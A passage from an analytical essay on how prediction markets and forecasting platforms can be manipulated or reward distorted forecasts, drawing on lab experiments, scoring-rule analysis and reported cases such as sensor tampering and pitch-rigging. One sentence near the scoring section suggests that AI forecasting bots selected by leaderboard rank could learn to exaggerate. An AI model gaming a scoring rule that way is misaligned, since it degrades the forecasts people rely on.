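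This differs from the coin-tosser's manufactured uncertainty because the manipulators earned their money from a bad decision, not from clearing up the confusion afterwards. But it shows that a minority can cheaply keep a market from settling a question.

### The cost of suspicion

The rounds in the second row of the table had no manipulators, and the highest price was on the true state 95% of the time. Yet managers who suspected manipulation followed the highest price only 76% of the time. Always voting with the market would have earned them an average of 374 units, but their actual votes were worth 237. Some of this might be chance, since there were only seven sessions of each kind. The rise in status quo votes, from 2% to 13%, was statistically significant at the 5% level, but the fall in votes for the right policy narrowly missed that level.

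When manipulators were actually present, the managers would have done better to ignore the market and choose the status quo, because their votes were worth less than the 100 units available from it. Following the highest price would have beaten the status quo on average, but many managers voted against the market even when its signal was clear. The highest price was on the true state in 25 of the 28 rounds with manipulators where it was at least four times the second highest.

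Caution can't explain this, because a cautious manager would have chosen the status quo. Some managers were evidently fooled, since the policy the manipulators wanted got about twice as many votes as the other wrong policy. Others seem to have rejected good information because they were trying to outguess the manipulators. Choo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu (2020) in which markets outperformed group discussion when some participants had a reason to mislead, yet people still said they trusted the groups more.

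A market's sponsor could therefore lose most of the benefit of accurate prices even when nobody manipulates them. A rule that keeps out people with a stake in the decision might help even if it prevents no manipulation, as long as the managers know about the rule.

### Why the manipulation results differ

In Hanson, Oprea and Porter's experiment, the manipulators all wanted a high price, so a trader who saw a generous bid knew which way to adjust for it. In Choo and colleagues' markets, the state that the manipulators wanted to promote changed from round to round. Announcing that manipulators were present helped the other traders a little, but they still didn't know which security to distrust.

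The markets also differed in how well they worked to begin with. Hanson, Oprea and Porter used a single asset, and according to Choo and colleagues, markets of that kind didn't fully combine the traders' information even without manipulators. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) tried to replicate the main findings of a 1988 experiment by Plott and Sunder, whose design influenced many later ones. It used enough participants to give a reliable answer, and the replication largely failed. Markets with a different combination of features did pool information reliably. This doesn't overturn the 2006 finding that manipulators did no harm, but that finding is less reassuring if the market had little accuracy to lose.

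The manipulators' resources also matter. Deck, Lin and Porter (2013) gave manipulators plenty of money and rewarded them only for misleading the forecasters watching the market. Prices became completely uninformative, and inexperienced forecasters did worse than if they had ignored the prices. I don't think the three experiments disagree about whether markets resist manipulation.

 They set different manipulators against different markets, and the harm grew when the manipulators were harder to predict or had more to spend.

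All of these experiments involved modest sums. The Exeter students were paid a little over £20 on average. A successful deception earned £10, but only if the computer later drew that round for payment, a one-in-seven chance. Someone with a large sum at stake and weeks to prepare might manipulate far more skilfully, but a larger market would also attract professional traders who profit from correcting bad prices. The experiments don't show which side would gain more. Fourteen short rounds also can't show whether managers who relied on a market for a year would learn when to trust it. Choo and colleagues found no systematic effect of experience within a session.

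### When traders can affect the outcome

In the Exeter markets, the computer fixed the true state before trading began, so no trader could profit by changing it. In *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) study traders who can profit this way, using a mathematical model with no human participants.

Two employees, Alice and Bob, work on a project and trade on whether it will succeed. Every week, each of them chooses whether to work hard and then posts a probability in a market that uses a quadratic score, like the Brier score. The project's chance of success is the share of weeks in which they worked hard, weighted by how much each person's work matters. If they matter equally and the project lasts two weeks, each week of hard work by either person adds 25 percentage points to that chance.

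Suppose everyone has worked hard so far, only Bob's last week remains, and the price is already 100%. If he works, the project is certain to succeed and he earns nothing from the market. If he loafs, its chance of success falls to 75%, which raises the entropy of the outcome from zero to 0.81 bits. He can then expect to earn 0.0625 points by correcting the price to reflect the uncertainty he created.

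This temptation changes Bob's behavior only if he is nearly indifferent about working. If hard work brings him a net gain of more than 0.0625 points, he will do it despite the market. If it brings him a net loss, he would have loafed anyway. Di and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for two and four rounds. When the net gain or loss from effort is within a suitable range, both employees behave as they would have without the market and report honestly. When effort brings neither a net gain nor a net loss, they may loaf and misreport.

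An employer can use the result by comparing what a worker could win in the market with what the job already offers for good work. The result is less reassuring than "incentive compatible" suggests, because a market can be honest even when two employees never work hard. The proof also assumes that workers are rewarded for effort at the end of each week, whereas a real manager may take months to notice loafing. It further assumes that each trader expects the other not to plan ahead. Experiments are still needed to find out whether real employees would sabotage a project for a small market profit.

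### People who are drawn to randomness

People may also seek out uncertainty when nobody pays them to resolve it. Modirshanechi (2023), in *Curiosity-driven exploration*, distinguishes surprise, information gain and *novelty* as three things that might attract a curious person or program. Novelty is −log P(s), where P(s) is how often they have encountered a situation s. It doesn't depend on whether they could predict s this time.

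Surprise, information gain and novelty differ in a room that shows one of 32 pictures at random. Once a visitor has learned that all the pictures are equally likely, each still gives 5 bits of surprise but almost no information gain. Its novelty depends on where else the visitor has been. If they have spent half their time in the room, each picture makes up 1/64 of what they have seen and has 6 bits of novelty, while a corridor that makes up an eighth of what they have seen has 3 bits. Someone who seeks novelty will therefore keep returning to the room long after they have stopped learning from it, though places they neglect will gradually become more attractive.

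In *The Curse of Optimism* (2022), Modirshanechi and colleagues had people search for rewards in an environment with one highly random region that contained no reward. Participants kept returning to that region. This pattern matched a model based on seeking novelty but not one based on seeking information gain, which predicts that people would have lost interest in the region.

The participants were more distracted when they were more optimistic about finding other rewards. Some of their wandering may therefore have been a reasonable search for money, since it is hard to be sure that a large, changing region contains nothing valuable. Hope of a reward and a liking for novelty would both draw people back to such a region, and a short laboratory task can't establish how strong either effect would be in everyday life.

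The experiment resembles those in which an artificial agent walks into a patch of noise more than those in which the agent can produce noise with a remote control. Participants could choose to visit the random region, but the experimenters had put the randomness there and didn't pay them for each thing they learned. Their behaviour is evidence that randomness attracts people, but it doesn't show that people would create more of it to earn a reward for finding out what happened.

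## Cases from forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Traders in laboratory markets play for small sums, and the experimenters know the right answer. On live platforms people can win hundreds of thousands of dollars, and investigators have to work out afterwards what each person knew and why they acted. In the reported cases, people withhold or distort information, trade on a secret, tamper with the record that settles a bet, or cause the event they have bet on. Trading on a secret only removes existing uncertainty, but the other three can leave people worse informed than if nobody had offered money for good forecasts.

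### Keeping rivals in the dark

Forecasting tournaments usually compare contestants with one another, so each contestant gains when the others make mistakes. Sempere and Lawsen argue in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) that this discourages contestants from sharing what they know and can even reward them for misleading others.

There is some evidence that forecasters on Metaculus withhold information from their competitors. Of the ten highest-ranked forecasters at the time, five commented on fewer than one in ten of the questions they forecast, and only one commented on more than a quarter. That alone proves little, because writing comments takes effort even when nobody is competing. But one top-ten forecaster also reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that it was better not to share. After a disappointing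 first round, the organisers of a Metaculus tournament with $50,000 in prizes began requiring at least three comments from each participant. These forecasters behaved much like the traders who wait in election-type markets.

Sempere and Lawsen's example of deliberate deception is hypothetical. Suppose a platform subtracts the average Brier penalty of the other contestants from each contestant's own. If eleven people forecast an event at 80% and it happens, each has a penalty of 0.04 and nobody is ahead. If one of them also opened ten fake accounts and forecast 20% from each, the other 20 accounts would have an average penalty of 0.34, and the cheat would appear to beat them by 0.30. The crowd's combined forecast would be much worse.

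ReplicationMarkets asked people to predict which scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. It paid some prizes long before those results came in, based on an algorithm's estimate from everyone's survey answers. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes the organisers as saying that a coordinated "attack" accounted for about a third of the surveys in one round. The organisers caught it and calculated that it would otherwise have changed some forecasts and prizes, though less than they had feared.

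A fake poll also increased uncertainty in a real-money market. In July 2017 an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan, by 30% to 26%. The next day, shares in Stabenow's re-election on the betting site PredictIt fell from 78 cents to 63 before recovering to 70. If these prices are read as probabilities, uncertainty about the race rose from 0.76 to 0.95 bits and then fell to 0.88. Anyone who knew the poll was fake could have bought at 63 cents and sold at 70 the same day, making an 11% profit for partly correcting an error the poll had introduced.

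It isn't clear that the people behind the poll did this. The political scientist Michael McDonald thought they mainly wanted to make fools of the press and only secondarily to move the market, and Delphi Analytica denied that moving markets was its purpose. The poll may also have affected the race. Kid Rock shared it and soon afterwards promised to take a "hard look" at running.

### Scores that reward poor forecasts

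Some platform rules distort forecasts without giving anyone a reason to mislead others. Contestants who want the lowest average Brier penalty, for example, should avoid hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average penalty of 0.09 should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know the probability exactly. A perfect forecast of 20% has an expected penalty of 0.16, which would worsen their average. This rule rewards forecasters for having little uncertainty rather than for reducing it, but it doesn't lead them to create uncertainty, because skipping a question doesn't make it harder to answer.

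Scoring forecasters against the crowd changes which questions are worth answering. Someone who is certain that an event won't happen can barely beat a crowd that puts the chance at 5%, so if the platform averages these comparisons, the question isn't worth answering even for them. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, an earlier post on the same subject, points out that contestants will instead look for questions on which the crowd is badly wrong. That is often a good use of their time, but it also means a forecaster might want the crowd to be wrong.

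When a platform adds up points across questions, as Metaculus did in 2021, the easiest way to climb the rankings is to copy the crowd's forecast on every question. Sempere and Lawsen found that at least one of the top ten forecasters had been less accurate per question than the crowd. Copying also makes the crowd's forecast slower to reflect new information, because people who copy rarely return to update their forecasts.

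Good Judgment Open had a more surprising fault. It averaged each forecaster's Brier penalty over the time a question was open, and an early resolution shortened that time. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and can happen only in the first two weeks of a question that would otherwise run for a year. If it happens, the forecast for those two weeks makes up the whole score. If it doesn't, that forecast makes up only 2/52 of the score. A forecaster who reports p at the start and zero afterwards therefore has an expected penalty of

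0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p²,

which is lowest when p is 74%. For a 1% chance confined to the first day of a two-year question, the best report is 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.)

Researchers found one forecasting question that fits this pattern. Forecasts that Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 started far too high and then fell. The researchers doubt that anyone exaggerated on purpose. Forecasters may have learned to exaggerate from their scores, or those who happened to exaggerate may have risen in the rankings. One question isn't enough to distinguish these explanations from ordinary misjudgement.

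The remedy is to divide by the time the question was originally meant to stay open. Metaculus already did this, though it confused new users, who wondered why questions that resolved early earned them so little. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had known about the fault since a US government forecasting programme years earlier, when other participants voted against fixing it. The in-house platform for its professional forecasters used a proper scoring rule.

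Prizes for the top few forecasters reward exaggeration, as the theory of rank prizes predicts. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time when it distorted two of its five answers.

A Metaculus representative, replying to *Incentive Problems*, preferred longer contests to prize lotteries and thought more than 20 questions would probably be enough. Another of the simulations casts doubt on that figure. With 100 contestants and 30 questions that asked for a range of values, a perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while some less accurate forecasters did so about 15% because their scores varied more.

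Sempere and Lawsen also propose rewarding contestants for the accuracy of the crowd's forecast as well as their own, so that sharing a good argument would pay. The organisers would have to pay each contestant directly for their score, because dividing a fixed prize according to the scores would make contestants rivals again. This means the organisers couldn't know the total cost in advance.

All these incentives now apply to AI systems. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports that the ten best bots on Metaculus statistically tied with ten professional forecasters. A developer who keeps whichever bot ranks highest could unintentionally select for exaggeration.

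### Trading on a secret

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Prosecutors say that Gannon Van Dyke, a special forces soldier who helped plan and carry out the raid, placed $33,000 in bets in the week before it on Polymarket, a prediction market that takes cryptocurrency. The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* reports that he bet on Maduro soon losing office and US forces soon entering Venezuela. Winnings of $400,000 on that stake imply that he paid an average of about 8 cents per dollar of payout.

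Van Dyke pleaded not guilty to charges that include wire fraud and theft of government information, and jury selection began on 7 December 2026. His lawyers argue that the information was publicly available and that the military's rules on such bets were unclear. According to Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, the trial must also settle whether the bets were legally "swaps", a type of financial contract that US commodities law covers.

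If the prosecutors are right, Van Dyke betrayed a secret but didn't create uncertainty. They don't allege that anyone launched the raid to win a bet. People were uncertain because the plan was secret, and each purchase would have made the market price more accurate. Removing that uncertainty too soon was dangerous because a jump in the price could have warned Maduro.

*Mantic Monday*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who want information. It describes a bet, placed twelve hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize was announced, that raised the market's estimate of María Corina Machado's chance of winning from 4% to 73%. The trader made about $70,000, apparently after finding an unpublished draft on the Nobel website.

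Anyone watching the price had a much better forecast, but only for twelve hours, and it is hard to see how they could have used it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that such profits reward snooping and force everyone to spend money on secrecy. An insider could also delay an announcement in order to trade first, which would fit the pattern this report describes because the delay would prolong the uncertainty.

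### Tampering with the record

A bet pays according to a record of the event, such as a thermometer reading or a news report, and changing the record may be easier than changing the event. Polymarket reportedly settled bets on the temperature in Paris using a single sensor near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport. On 6 April 2026 the sensor's reading jumped 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, although other sources showed different figures, according to Euronews (2026). Most traders had expected about 18°C. One trader who had bet heavily on more than 21°C made almost €30,000.

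It happened again on 15 April, when the sensor suddenly showed a higher temperature than anywhere else in Paris and an anonymous trader collected $21,398 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Euronews gives the date as 19 April. Meteorologists concluded that the rise couldn't have been natural. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), technicians from the national weather service, Météo-France, checked the data and the station, and the service then filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering. Police opened an investigation. A rumour that somebody used a hair dryer on the sensor remains unverified.

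If a trader did heat the sensor, the case meets all three conditions for manufactured uncertainty: the bet paid more the further the price was from the recorded result, the trader controlled that result, and Paris ended up with a false temperature record. The manipulation would have been possible because the market settled on a single instrument's reading rather than on temperatures across the city. If the market used the median of several stations, a cheat would have to tamper with most of them.

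A map also settled a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. *Mantic Monday* recounts that the price was falling towards zero when, a few hours before the deadline, the Institute for the Study of War changed its map to show the town in Russian hands. Polymarket paid those who had bet on a capture, and the Russian advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the change "unapproved" and dismissed a member of staff. *Mantic Monday* guesses that the cheat made around half a million dollars.

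Waiting a day before settling would probably have defeated this trick, because the false advance disappeared so quickly. A delay would also help with honest mistakes. In March 2025 Kalshi, the largest US-based prediction market, settled a bet on the size of the Oscars audience using the first figure the New York Times published. The newspaper reported a higher figure the next day, but Kalshi didn't change the result.

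Traders can also target the people who interpret the record. When people dispute a result on Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it, and those on the losing side forfeit money to the winners. Voters therefore earn money by agreeing with the majority, which gives them a reason to vote for the truth only as long as they expect the others to do so.

That expectation failed in March 2025 in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. According to *Mantic Monday*, a group that had bet on "yes" called for a vote when they expected Polymarket's staff to be away and few others to vote. With two minutes left, an employee recommended "no", saw it was too late to change the result, and switched to "yes", which won with 99% of the vote. The blog describes this as the only real breakdown among the disputes it covers and attributes the others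 to ambiguous rules.

### Causing the event

The clearest proven case comes from sports betting. On 7 December 2026 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted the baseball pitcher Emmanuel Clase of conspiring with gamblers to rig his pitches. It convicted his Cleveland Guardians teammate Luis Ortiz of conspiring to launder money and acquitted him of three other charges. According to News 12's *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026), the case centred on 20 pitches between 2023 and 2025, 18 of them by Clase. Bettors won at least $460,000.

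Gamblers can bet on how fast a single pitch will be or on whether it will be a ball, meaning it misses the strike zone. Clase told friends in advance what he would throw. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he sometimes received a share of the winnings and sometimes supplied the money for the bets.

Suppose the odds imply a 35% chance that a pitch will be a ball. A bettor who knows that the pitcher will throw one on purpose gets back almost three times the stake, while anyone who trusts the odds has a forecast error of 1.51 bits. The plan makes the pitch perfectly predictable to the people in on it and harder to predict for everyone else. Without the bets, Clase would presumably have been trying to throw strikes.

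Players can also create this kind of error by playing less. The basketball player Jontay Porter pleaded guilty in 2024 to leaving games early so that bettors could win.

Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, showed how easily someone can decide a bet. Traders had bet on which words would come up in Coinbase's earnings call. At the end of the call, Armstrong said he had been following the market and read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, Blockchain, Staking, and Web3". *Mantic Monday* puts the market at about $50,000 and Armstrong's fortune at $10 billion. Armstrong later called it trolling, and the blog doesn't suggest that he bet on it. The case doesn't meet the first condition, because he earned nothing, but an employee who wrote the script could have done the same for money.

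The economist Alan Cole, quoted in *Mantic Monday*, finds some comfort in this difference in wealth. Markets that one person could easily manipulate tend to be small, and that person is usually rich. Clase is a strong counterexample, because he risked a five-year, $20 million contract for a scheme that earned his associates less than half a million dollars. In the model of two employees who bet on their own project, a worker with that much to lose would have kept pitching honestly. But real people may underestimate the chance of being caught, or do favours for friends.

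### What the exchanges can detect

Kalshi has about a dozen people watching for suspicious trades. Its head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, told ABC News (*'Survival is at stake'*, 2026) that the team searches social media and employment records for links between bettors and events. The team also compares customers' names with federal lists of salaried campaign staff, whom Kalshi bars from election markets. DeNault says these checks have prevented hundreds of cases of insider trading. Kalshi has also suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races.

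Name-matching catches only people who trade under their own names and whose connection is on record. It would have missed Clase, whose friends placed the bets. Polymarket's anonymous accounts make detection harder but not impossible. The company says it flagged Van Dyke's trades to the authorities itself.

Investigators also use these checks to look for people who knew more than they should have, but when they find one, they still have to establish whether that person changed anything. Trading records alone couldn't have shown that somebody had interfered with the sensor in Paris. Meteorologists found the evidence by comparing the sensor's readings with others and inspecting the equipment. When a bet depends on a measurement, the people who maintain the instrument may be better placed than the exchange to catch a cheat.

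By May 2026, Congress was threatening a crackdown, while the exchanges argued that they could police themselves. One reader of Astral Codex Ten proposed that officials swear an oath not to bet on their own official acts. The oath would make the duty clear and weaken a defence like Van Dyke's, but an official could still tip off a friend.

### Do traders see it coming?

Another reader suggested that the problem should correct itself, because traders who know that somebody can control an event will allow for it when they trade, and the manipulator will make less.

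Suppose an official would normally take some unusual step 2% of the time, and a share that pays $1 if it happens costs 2 cents. The official can buy shares, take the step, and make a profit of $49 for every dollar spent. If suspicious traders raise the price to 30 cents, that profit falls to $2.33. But the official can now buy the opposite side for 70 cents, behave normally, and make 43 cents on the dollar. Suspicion has reduced the largest possible profit, but the official can still profit from controlling the outcome. It has also replaced an accurate 2% forecast with a misleading 30% one, much as suspicion alone reduced the value of prices to the managers in the Exeter experiment.

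Many traders probably won't avoid such markets, even though doing so would leave too little money in them to be worth cheating for. People have always known that athletes can lose on purpose, and they still bet on sports. As a third reader pointed out, sports leagues rely on scrutiny and severe penalties, rather than the odds, to deal with cheating.

These cases don't show how common manipulation is. *Mantic Monday* estimates that Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi about five thousand, so a handful of scandals could mean that cheating is very rare. Some apparent scandals will also be coincidences. In January 2026 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, ended a briefing 36 seconds before the 65-minute mark, and the price of "less than 65 minutes" went from 2% to 100%. Many people online suspected manipulation, but Cole calculated that Leavitt could have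 won only about $4,000. If each of Kalshi's five thousand monthly markets had one outcome correctly priced at 2%, about a hundred of those unlikely outcomes would happen every month without any cheating.

The known cases could equally be a small part of the total, because large wins on unlikely outcomes attract attention. In October 2026 Kalshi was examining even a handful of small bets that had correctly named the next press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026). As one of the blog's readers observed, a careful insider would do better to make 5% or 10% at a time on outcomes everyone already expected, since those wins would not look suspicious.

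The number of investigations doesn't show whether a larger share of trades is dishonest either. Kalshi opened more than 200 in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026. Over roughly the same period, trading on prediction markets grew from millions of dollars a month to billions, and Kalshi made policing insider trading its top priority, so investigations would probably have increased even if the share of dishonest trades had fallen.
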